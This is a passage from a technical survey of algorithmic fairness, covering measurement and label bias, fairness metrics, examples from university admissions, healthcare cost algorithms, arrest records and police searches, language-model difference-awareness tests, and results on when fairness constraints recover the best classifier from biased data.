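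One objection is that this therapy benefits only the people who need it, whereas almost every applicant wants a university place. The paper replies that admission to an overly demanding university can harm a student, and that parole can harm a prisoner who reoffends. This is only a partial answer, because the example also depends on perfect prediction and enough therapy for everyone. When places are scarce and predictions uncertain, there is usually another rule under which a rejected applicant would have done better. The example disproves the general rule, but demographic parity might still be right for admissions.

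In the other counterexample, data scientists train a model to send rescue drones during a flood to where they will save the most lives. Most orange people live in the densely populated city, where a drone is more likely to make a successful rescue, and most green people live in the suburbs, so orange people are ten times as likely to be saved. The authors stipulate that the groups live apart because of a slight, innate preference for neighbours from their own group, and that injustice played no part. The rule therefore doesn't require demographic parity. They think fairness still requires it, because everyone needs rescue equally and nobody should have a worse chance of survival for living in a suburb. If they are right, demographic parity can be required even when injustice didn't cause the group difference.

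They admit that this example is less robust. Sending more drones to the suburbs would save fewer people overall, so they recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number saved. It also isn't clear that the example favours demographic parity over equal opportunity. Everyone stranded by the flood needs rescue, so equal rescue rates are also equal rates among people in need, which is equal opportunity with need as the label. The paper concludes that the cause of a difference is not enough to choose a constraint, and suggests also examining how decisions distribute benefits and harms.

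### Individual fairness under different assumptions

Suppose an applicant from A complains that the university rejected them and accepted someone from B with a lower test score. Researchers often describe this as a conflict between individual fairness and group fairness. Binns argues that the real conflict is between worldviews, because each kind of fairness has a version to suit either one:

| Assumed cause of the disparity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
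|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted for group | Demographic parity |

If the university believes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from B by an average of 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from B as equivalent to a 1600 from A. The rejected applicant then has no complaint under individual fairness either, unless they dispute the adjustment. Friedler and colleagues linked individual fairness to WYSIWYG, but this adjusted version fits WAE. Binns also argues that individual fairness doesn't treat people as unique individuals, because it gives everyone with the same features the same result and so still generalises about a group, though a smaller one.

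The row for unjust structures combines measurement bias with life's bias, although they have different consequences. If the SAT understates the ability of applicants from B by 100 points, adding 100 points to their scores makes predictions more accurate. If bad schools reduced their actual ability, the same adjustment makes predictions less accurate, and the students may need extra teaching after admission. A university that is sure of the cause still has to decide how much of the inequality to correct. Binns considers this question politically fraught and suggests that institutions also look for ways to change the unjust structures.

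Assumptions about causes can greatly affect decisions even when they barely affect accuracy. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) studies how agents with different causal models draw different conclusions from the same data. Álvarez simulated two loan officers using German records of 1,000 loan applicants. Their models were identical except that the first allowed gender to affect credit risk directly. Each officer learned from 700 of the records, then approved any of the other 300 applicants whose predicted probability of being a good risk was at least 0.70.

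The first officer approved 24% of women and 83% of men, and the second approved 44% of women and 61% of men. They disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants, yet they were almost equally good at ranking applicants by risk, with scores of 0.563 and 0.555 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Álvarez regards preferring the second officer as a value judgement about which causal model should be the reference. The size of the disagreement may not be typical, because both models predicted poorly and the choice of cutoff mattered. In a related test that set every applicant's gender first to female and then to male, the first officer's approval gap was largest at a cutoff of exactly 0.70.

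### Metrics that preserve or transform bias

In 2020, the pandemic prevented A-level exams in England, so the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to predict students' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results, so strong students at weak schools received lower marks than they deserved. After protests, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. This corrected a form of mismeasurement, but it did nothing about the unequal education behind the schools' past results. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* that fairness metrics often have the same limitation.

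They call a metric bias preserving if a perfect classifier, one that reproduces the labels without error, always satisfies it, and bias transforming otherwise. Of 20 metrics in a 2018 review, 13 are bias preserving, including equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Demographic parity is bias transforming. A university that predicted graduation perfectly would satisfy every bias-preserving metric, whether the gap in graduation rates between groups came from bad records, bad schools or neither.

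This definition resembles Yeom and Tschantz's requirement that a perfect predictor satisfy the constraint, but Yeom and Tschantz meant a predictor of the construct. Under WYSIWYG, the "bias" that these metrics preserve is a real difference. Wachter and colleagues use "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic tendency to make positive decisions about one group more often than another. They acknowledge that someone who sees no problem in existing inequality could reject their objection to preserving it.

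They recommend bias-transforming metrics because they believe European Union law is meant to change unequal conditions as well as prevent new discrimination. As a general moral rule, the recommendation fails in the prenatal therapy example, where the perfect test is the right one to use even though it reproduces an unjust difference. The classification is more useful as a reminder that anyone who adopts equalized odds has already accepted the gap in the labels. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan, 2023) finds that such normative assumptions often remain implicit in both legal reasoning and computer science.

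### Does fairness require parity at all?

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that parity constraints are requirements of fairness under any worldview. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin at random and then go at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label showing its probability of landing heads. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the probability is above 0.5. No algorithm can be expected to predict better, and this one takes no account of rooms. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

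| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, out of those that land heads | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Predicted heads, out of those that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Land heads, out of those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. It satisfies only one of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, which is calibration. Both worldviews are true in this example, since the rooms have the same rate of heads and the records of how the coins landed are accurate. The algorithm still violates the constraints because the coins in room A are easier to predict.

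A single fair algorithm that violates a criterion shows that fairness does not require that criterion. Hedden argues that the algorithm would remain fair even if people received payoffs based on its predictions. He accepts that rooms are unlike race or gender, which affect people's lives and have been grounds for oppression. He also accepts that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness. His argument doesn't prove that calibration is required. He supports calibration separately, arguing that a given score should mean the same thing for everyone.

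In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a conclusion about coins may not apply to people. One obvious difference is that each coin is labelled with its true probability, whereas a bank has to estimate a borrower's probability from other people's records, which may reflect the clerks' leniency as well as those people's circumstances.

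Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a more general principle, that a decision rule is fair only if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their morally arbitrary traits. For the coins, the answer depends on what justifies a benefit. If landing heads justifies it, the algorithm is unfair, because people whose coins land heads have a 90% chance of the right prediction in room A and 60% in room B. If the probability on the label justifies it, the algorithm is fair, because people with identical coins get identical predictions in either room.

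The university faces the same choice. The principle requires equal opportunity if future graduation justifies admission, but a single cutoff is fair if the estimated probability of graduating justifies it. Neither WAE nor WYSIWYG settles which of the two justifies admission. A compromise may be possible, since *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes Spanning, a weaker relative of calibration that can be combined with equalized odds outside trivial cases.

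### Factual and value-based differences in language models

The distinction between a fact about groups and a decision about how to treat them also matters for language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 treated any differentiation between groups as a fault. They created tests for difference awareness, the ability to distinguish between groups when there is good reason to. Their descriptive questions are about facts, such as whether an American synagogue may consider only Reform Jews when hiring an executive director (it may). Their normative questions depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts.

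There are four descriptive and four normative tests, each with 2,000 questions. In half of the questions the correct answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. The researchers report two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among the 1,000 questions where the groups should be distinguished.
- Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers, divided by the same number plus the cases where the model wrongly distinguished between groups that it should have treated alike.

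Random guessing gives one third on both measures. The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on established fairness tests but seldom exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. In three of the larger models, instructions to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness, especially on normative questions. These instructions could also make factual answers worse, so that a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then deny it. Instructions to notice differences improved difference awareness but reduced contextual awareness.

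The normative scores measure agreement with particular values, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests whose values they accept. The questions are also multiple choice, and half of the tests are explicitly about the United States.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut. They used only the normative tests and prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to classify whether a question called for different treatment before answering it. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But some of the gain may come from a new shortcut. On the affirmative-action test, eight of the ten models classified more than 96% of the questions as calling for different treatment, when the correct figure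 was 50%. Giving models the correct classification also barely changed their final answers on two of the four tests.

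## Can evidence show whether a group difference is real or a product of measurement?

Friedler and colleagues call the worldviews axioms because nobody can observe the construct. But the university could look for evidence beyond its graduation records, for instance by tracing students who left without a degree to find out how many graduated later or elsewhere. Researchers have checked health and crime records in similar ways, and some of the results fit neither WAE nor WYSIWYG.

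### Checking a label against other measures

Social scientists have long used methods for measuring constructs, which are things they can't observe, such as intelligence and political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to algorithms. Linking a construct to something observable always requires assumptions. The documentation for COMPAS, for example, defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years, which treats arrest as a substitute for crime. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures its construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is always a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects, including whether the measurements look plausible, cover the whole construct, and accidentally pick up something else.

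Convergent validity is the aspect that bears most directly on worldviews. A measure has it when it agrees with other, already validated measures of the same construct. For example, Jacobs and Wallach cite a study which found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but that men do it more often and by more. Someone who relied on the profiles would overestimate the height difference between the sexes, and measuring people with a tape would show how much of that difference was real.

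Risk of reoffending cannot be measured directly, so an analyst can only compare one imperfect measure with another, and agreement between them may mean little. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably correlate with the scores of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes. This correlation would be falsely reassuring because all the tools would share the same weakness.

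### Medical costs and illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They obtained its scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients from 2013 to 2015, and the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm did not use race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs.

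| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost, all patients | $8,442 | $7,540 |
| Average number of active chronic conditions, all patients | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Average cost at the median risk score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile of risk | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was calibrated for cost, because black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But it was not calibrated for illness, because black patients had more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. This mattered most at the 97th percentile, because the hospital automatically identified patients above it for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above that line with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin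 were equally ill. This raised the black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cause was the use of cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes care harder to get even for insured people, and distrust of the health system. An algorithm that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill black patients were.

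To see how much the choice of label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

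This evidence counts against both worldviews. Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but only 12% higher costs. WAE was false because Black patients were sicker, and WYSIWYG was false because costs understated the difference. Demographic parity would have made matters worse, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and equal selection rates would have lowered their share of the programme from 17.7% to about 12%.

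The argument depends on diagnoses and laboratory results reflecting need with less racial distortion than costs do. Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, and black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so the records may have missed some of their illness. If so, the real gap is larger than the study found, which strengthens the conclusion. But the study could not establish what the programme was for. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that reducing costs was one of its aims. If that had been the only aim, cost would have been the construct as well as the label.

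### Arrests and offending

No laboratory test shows whether someone has committed a crime, so researchers study drug offences by asking people whether they have used or sold drugs. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans use or sell drugs at least as often as black Americans, whereas black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The comparison assumes that both groups answer equally honestly and offend in similar ways. Someone who sells drugs every day on a street corner, for example, is easier to catch than someone who occasionally uses them at home. But only a large difference in honesty or habits would explain a twofold gap.

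Police usually discover drug offences by looking for them, so the records depend heavily on where and whom they search. Violent crime normally has a victim who can report it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, give three reasons why researchers have trusted arrests for violence more:

- Police have much less discretion over whether to make an arrest.
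- The racial mix of offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the racial mix of people arrested.
- In several studies of violent crimes known to the police, black offenders were less likely than white offenders to be arrested.

The comparison with victims' reports is the closest thing to a second measure of violent offending. Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, used a national survey covering about 151,000 households, which asks victims to describe the people who attacked them. These are the shares for rape, robbery and assault:

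| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders described by victims, all incidents | 52.2% | 28.9% | 14.2% |
| Offenders described by victims, incidents reported to police | 48.3% | 34.9% | 12.6% |
| People arrested | 45.9% | 33.0% | 17.6% |

The black and white shares of offenders are close to their shares of arrests for incidents that reached the police, but less close for all incidents. Taken at face value, the figures in the top and bottom rows imply about 30% more arrests per black offender than per white offender. Most of that difference would come from which crimes people report rather than from what the police do afterwards. A risk assessment tool trained on arrests would reproduce the distortion whichever of these caused it.

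The survey also has limits, since it records what victims perceived, and in 14% of incidents they gave no race or ethnicity. Beck warns that victims may fail to recognise Hispanic offenders, which could explain part of the gap in the last column. Sampling error is also large. For serious violence, which excludes simple assault, black people were 42.8% of offenders in reported incidents and 36.1% of those arrested. That difference was not statistically significant, so the survey can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

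Matching national shares can also hide differences that cancel out. Fogliato, Xiang and their co-authors examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, either of whom could be black or white. Within states, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, mainly because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into crimes with black victims and that black communities with a history of heavy policing may cooperate less.

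They also used a regression to try to separate the effect of the offender's race from that of other circumstances, such as the use of a weapon. The estimated effect changed size and even direction depending on which crimes they included, so they doubt that any single number describes it. The data leave out unreported crimes, and they conclude that the data alone can't be used to correct the bias.

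These studies support different conclusions about different kinds of arrest records. Drug arrest records probably exaggerate the racial difference in offending, while records of arrests for robbery and assault may understate the difference among crimes known to the police. Analysts often predict violent arrests instead of all arrests, which probably reduces measurement bias but does not justify assuming WYSIWYG.

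### How large must label bias be to overturn a finding?

An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large a bias would have to be to change a conclusion, even when nobody knows its actual size. The university's two groups, for example, would have equal success rates if 20 of the 60 people in B who miss the six-year deadline eventually succeeded and none of the 40 in A did. The university could then ask whether it is plausible that a third of B's recorded failures are really successes.

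Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS in a 2020 paper. They assumed that there were no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the records of black defendants were accurate. They then supposed that some share h of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. The paper's supplement drops the assumption about black defendants, and h is then best understood as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants.

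If h is 12%, both groups reoffend at the same rate, as WAE requires. One might expect COMPAS's unequal error rates to disappear as well, since unequal base rates are what make the fairness constraints conflict. They do not. According to the records, COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to 23% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and a low-risk rating to 48% of those who did. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. Reclassifying the hidden reoffenders changes the white rates in a way that depends on their COMPAS ratings:

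- The gap in false positive rates shrinks only if fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high-risk ratings.
- The gap in false negative rates shrinks only if more than 52% of them did.

The two conditions can't both hold, so at least one gap stays the same or grows. If the true figure is between 23% and 52%, both gaps grow. So WAE could be true of reoffending while COMPAS was even more unequal than ProPublica reported.

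Whether a tool is found to be calibrated can also depend on how many reoffenders were never arrested. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration on the recorded data, but it would fail if just 20 more white defendants with a score of eight out of ten had reoffended without being arrested. By contrast, a tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. It would have been calibrated for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and were distributed across the scores in a particular way.

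The method's weakness is that its few assumptions can leave a very wide range of possible answers. COMPAS ranks white defendants by risk with an accuracy of 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With h at 12%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. It would reach those extremes only if the hidden reoffenders were the defendants with the lowest or highest scores, which is unlikely, but the data can't rule it out. An analyst could narrow the range by assuming that every reoffender in a group has the same chance of arrest. But arrest rates varied greatly by place and type of crime in the incident data from the 16 states, which makes that assumption hard to believe.

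### Combining decision rates with outcome rates

Other statistical tests look for bias in decisions, including those that produce the records. Police searches are an example, because officers can record drug possession only if they find the drugs. A benchmark test compares how often each group receives a given decision, but it can mislead if the groups differ in ways the analyst hasn't measured. An outcome test, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, compares how often decisions about each group turn out well. If the students a university accepts from one group graduate more often than those it accepts from another, the university may have held the first group to a higher standard.

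In the running example, an outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against A. Everyone faces the same cutoff of 0.5, but 71% of those accepted from A graduate, compared with 67% of those accepted from B. This is infra-marginality again, since more of the applicants from A are well above the cutoff.

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) combines the two tests. The combined test indicates that a group faces a higher cutoff only if the group has both a lower acceptance rate and a higher success rate among those accepted. Group A has a higher acceptance rate, so the test correctly gives no evidence of discrimination against it. If the university required a graduation probability of 0.8 for B and 0.5 for A, it would accept 10% of B, of whom 80% would graduate, and 70% of A, of whom 71% would graduate. Both tests would then indicate a stricter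 standard for B.

The combined test is guaranteed to be right under monotonicity, which means that the share of people who belong to a given group either keeps rising or keeps falling as the probability of success rises. The university's applicants meet this condition, because A makes up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of them at the four levels. Under monotonicity, one group is stronger than the other both overall and among people above any cutoff.

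If B has the lower acceptance rate and the higher success rate, its cutoff must be higher than A's. Suppose it were not. If B were the stronger group, the university would accept at least as large a share of B as of A, which contradicts the acceptance rates. If B were the weaker group, those accepted from B would succeed no more often than those accepted from A, which contradicts the success rates.

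In their 2024 preprint, Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. Searching a group on weaker evidence is the sign of discrimination here, so they looked for groups that officers searched more often but with less success. They found this pattern for black people in 33 agencies and for Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

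This helps explain why drug records might be biased. If officers search black people on weaker evidence, they will tend to catch a larger share of the black people who carry drugs. But the test can't show how many people in each group carry them. It covers decisions to search people after a stop, not decisions to stop them, and it can't distinguish deliberate discrimination from honest misjudgement of risk.

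The test can also fail if success is easier to predict in one group. In an example from the preprint, a lender applies the same cutoff to everyone but approves 38% of one group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The test wrongly indicates discrimination against the group with fewer approvals. Gaebler and Goel found that monotonicity held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the test was nearly always right when it gave a definite answer.

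The test also needs unbiased outcomes, which is a more serious limitation for choosing a worldview. Gaebler and Goel think that police probably record contraband accurately, but other labels are less reliable. Suppose the university accepts 10 applicants from B under the stricter cutoff and eight of them succeed, but its biased records miss two of the eight. B's recorded success rate falls from 80% to 60%, below A's 71%, so the test no longer detects the stricter standard.

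### What the data leave open

In the hybrid worldview of Yeom and Tschantz, a share α of the observed gap is real. The university's records fit any value of α. If they are accurate, α is 1. If they miss 10 successes in B, the true rates are 60% and 50%, and α is 0.5. If they miss 20, α is 0. The table of graduates is the same in all three cases, so a larger sample of the same records would not help determine α. Similarly, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing among them generally requires experiments or expert knowledge in addition to the data.

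A second measure helps only as far as its own bias is known. Any measured gap is the real gap plus the measure's distortion. Suppose the university asks employers about its former students and finds a gap of 12 percentage points in satisfactory ratings, compared with 20 in graduation. Subtracting one from the other removes the real gap and leaves 8 points, the difference between the two distortions. If employers are unbiased, the real gap is 12 points and α is 0.6. If prejudice accounts for the whole gap in their ratings, the real gap is zero and α is 0. If their ratings understate the real gap by 8 points, the full 20-point graduation gap is real and α is 1. A third measure would not settle the question either, unless the university had an independent reason to trust at least one of the three.

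## Can a fairness constraint correct for biased labels?

If the university's graduation records are accurate, a fairness constraint can only reduce the number of correct decisions. If the records miss some of group B's successes, a constraint that lowers accuracy on the records could raise accuracy on the construct they are meant to measure. Whether it does depends on how the errors arose and whether the best rule for the construct satisfies the constraint.

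### A known bias changes the cutoff

Suppose the records list one in five of B's true graduates as non-graduates, perhaps because those students finished elsewhere, and that this is equally likely to happen to any graduate in B. The records for A are accurate. For an applicant from B,

recorded probability = 0.8 × true probability

so dividing by 0.8 gives the true probability:

| Recorded probability | Applicants in B | True probability | Expected true graduates |
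|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.75 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
| All | 100 | | 50 |

B's true base rate is 50%, but its recorded rate is 40%, and its recorded probabilities are 0.8 times the true ones. A cutoff of 0.5 on the true probability is therefore a cutoff of 0.4 on the recorded probability for B and 0.5 for A. An applicant from B with a recorded probability of 0.45 has a true probability of 0.56 and should get in, but an applicant from A with the same recorded probability should not. Both groups face the same standard on the construct, though it would look like two standards to anyone who saw only the recorded scores.

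The records also make the lower cutoff appear to reduce accuracy when it doesn't. The 30 applicants from B at 0.4 actually have an even chance of graduating, so accepting them leaves the expected number of correct decisions at 140. Calculated from the records, the number falls to 134.

This correction requires knowing the size of the bias, which is hard to establish. If every graduate in B is equally likely to be missing from the records, the scores limit the missing share to one in five, because a larger share would put the top ten applicants' true probability of graduating above 1. For the two groups to be equally successful, as WAE requires, the records would have to miss a larger share of the graduates among B's lower-scoring applicants.

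### Learning from data with missing positives

A fairness constraint might help an institution that does not know how large the bias is. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) asked when an algorithm trained only on biased data, with a fairness constraint applied to those same data, will find the rule that is most accurate on unbiased data.

In this model, each group has its own Bayes-optimal classifier. If one classifier were best for both groups, the algorithm could learn it from the accurate data on the advantaged group A alone. The two classifiers accept the same share p of their groups and have the same error rate e, below 1/2. These errors come from outcomes that the features cannot predict, not from mistakes in the records. Everyone their group's classifier accepts has a positive outcome with probability 1 − e, and everyone it rejects has one with probability e.

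Bias then affects the data on group B in one or both of two ways:

- In under-representation bias, some people drop out of the data at random. Blum and Stangl mostly consider missing positives, of whom a share β remains.
- In labelling bias, a share ν of B's positives stay in the data with a negative label.

In their main example, the best rule accepts half of B and has an error rate of 1/3, and only a third of B's positives remain in the data. Of the people the best rule accepts, 2/3 were originally positive and 1/3 negative. After the losses, 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of this group remain as positives and 3/9 as negatives. Negatives are now the majority even among the people the best rule accepts, so an algorithm that minimizes errors on these data rejects everyone in B. Its true accuracy in B is 50%, compared with 67% for the best rule.

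Only fairly severe bias keeps the algorithm from finding the best rule, so a fairness constraint has nothing to correct in milder cases. With an error rate of 1/3, the algorithm still finds the best rule without a constraint if more than half of B's positives remain in the data or, in the case of labelling bias, if fewer than a quarter of them have the wrong label.

If the university knew β, it could again use a lower cutoff. A true probability of 1/2 appears in the data as β / (1 + β), which is 1/4 when a third of the positives remain. The best rule accepts people whose recorded probability is 2/5 and rejects those whose recorded probability is 1/7, so a cutoff of 1/4 would separate them correctly.

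### How equal opportunity recovers the best rule

Equal opportunity can achieve the same result without an estimate of β. The best rule satisfies equal opportunity on the true data because both groups have the same p and e. It also satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. In the example, the rule accepts 2/3 of B's positives, and if positives disappear at random, it still accepts 2/3 of those that remain.

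The constraint also makes rejecting everyone in B less accurate overall, because B's true positive rate would then be zero and the algorithm would have to reject everyone in A as well. Among the people whom the best rule accepts, rejecting someone originally in B improves recorded accuracy by 3/9 − 2/9 = 1/9 of a decision on average, while rejecting someone in A reduces it by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Rejecting everyone is therefore worse than using the best rule unless B is more than three times as large as A.

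The general theorem allows both kinds of bias at once. Let r be B's share of the population, and let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of B's positives and negatives that remain in the data. Training with equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − eβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β₋ − e(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0

The first inequality means that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second that it has fewer than accepting everyone. To prove that these two comparisons are enough, Blum and Stangl start with any pair of classifiers that satisfies the constraint. They show how to change the pair, without adding recorded errors, until it departs from the best rule in only one direction and by the same amount in both groups. Recorded error then changes linearly with the size of the departure, so it must be lowest either at the best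 rule or when everyone gets the same decision.

If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and the error rate is below 1/3, both inequalities hold unless the bias removes or relabels all of B's positives. But the constraint can do harm when the inequalities fail. If B made up 80% of the population in the example, the algorithm would reject everyone in both groups. Without the constraint, it would at least have treated A correctly.

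### Why the other constraints recover less

Equalized odds works as well as equal opportunity when positives are missing, because this doesn't change the false positive rate. It fails when positives have the wrong label. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants of whom 50 would graduate, that the features predict this perfectly, and that the records show 10 of B's 50 graduates as non-graduates. The table compares the correct rule with a classifier that reproduces the records, errors included:

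| Measured on the records | Correct rule: A and B | Copy of the records: A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% and 50% | 50% and 40% |
| True positive rate | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% and 17% | 0% and 0% |
| Graduates among those accepted | 100% and 80% | 100% and 100% |

The correct rule accepts the 10 mislabelled graduates, whom the records count as false positives. It therefore fails equalized odds and predictive parity, while the classifier that copies the records passes both. Both classifiers satisfy equal opportunity, so that criterion permits the correct rule but cannot detect the bias. Demographic parity is the only criterion that the correct rule satisfies and the copy violates, which fits the lending experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. But it identifies the correct rule only because the groups really are equal.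 If B truly had 40 graduates, the same difference in acceptance rates would not indicate bias.

Demographic parity has a different weakness when people are missing from the data. Suppose prediction is perfect, half of each group is positive, and half of B's positives are missing. The best rule accepts half of A but only a third of the remaining people in B, so it violates demographic parity on the data and the constraint rules it out.

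Blum and Stangl's view that demographic parity is also inadequate for labelling bias seems too harsh. Labelling bias changes labels without removing anyone from the data, so the best rule still accepts equal shares of both groups. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give conditions for recovery with demographic parity. When labelling bias is the only bias, these reduce to the conditions for equal opportunity. Their conditions for missing positives are harder to accept, because the counterexample with perfect prediction meets them.

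An alternative to a constraint is to give B's recorded positives extra weight until they make up the same share of B as positives do of A. This works for either kind of bias alone but can fail when both occur. Suppose B has 80 people, of whom 20 are positive, and a classifier could identify those 20 perfectly. Two thirds of the 60 negatives are missing from the data, and half of the positives are labeled negative. The data then show 10 positives among 40 people. That is still 25%, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. Accepting exactly the 20 true positives and rejecting everyone in B each produce 10 errors on these labels, so the algorithm could choose either rule.

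### The assumption of equal base rates

Since p and e are the same for both groups, the model assumes equal base rates, which is WAE applied to outcomes. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for cases such as when groups commit a crime at similar rates but police arrest them for it at very different rates. The rule that equal opportunity recovers satisfies demographic parity in the true population, even when it violates parity on the biased data, so their result is consistent with Yeom and Tschantz, who connect WAE with demographic parity.

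Without equal base rates, the argument breaks down before any bias enters. The best rule's true positive rate is

p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

With an error rate of 1/3, the true positive rate is 75% for a group in which the rule accepts 60% and 57% for one in which it accepts 40%. Equal opportunity therefore excludes the best rule even if the data are perfect. The difference in base rates stops mattering only when prediction is perfect too. The university has the same problem after correcting for its missing graduates. The best rule accepts 83% of the future graduates in A and at most 80% in B. It reaches 80% only if the university admits everyone whose true probability of graduating is exactly 0.5.

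Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues tested the theory in simulations in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022). They generated data with three features and an error rate of 0.4, made B 20% of the population, and deleted varying shares of B's positive cases. They trained a simple model under equalized odds and measured how often it agreed with the best rule on new cases. Averaged over all levels of bias, agreement was 84% with 300 training cases, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000.

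With 3,000 cases, the unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of B's positives were missing. This fits the theory, since at this error rate an unconstrained algorithm should go wrong only when more than a third of those positives are missing. The constrained model did much worse when base rates differed. When the base rate was 80% in A and 50% in B, and 40% of B's positives were missing, it agreed with the best rule on only 42% of cases in B, which is worse than flipping a coin. Equalized odds also failed when the groups had different rates of label error, as the theory predicts.

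### Distributions on which fairness costs nothing

Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. They also relax several of the other assumptions. They let the error rate vary from person to person, provided that it stays below a limit under 1/2 and base rates remain equal. For other distributions, they let the classifier abstain when a person's probability is too close to 1/2. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity and the same inequalities hold, training on biased data reproduces its decisions wherever it does not abstain.

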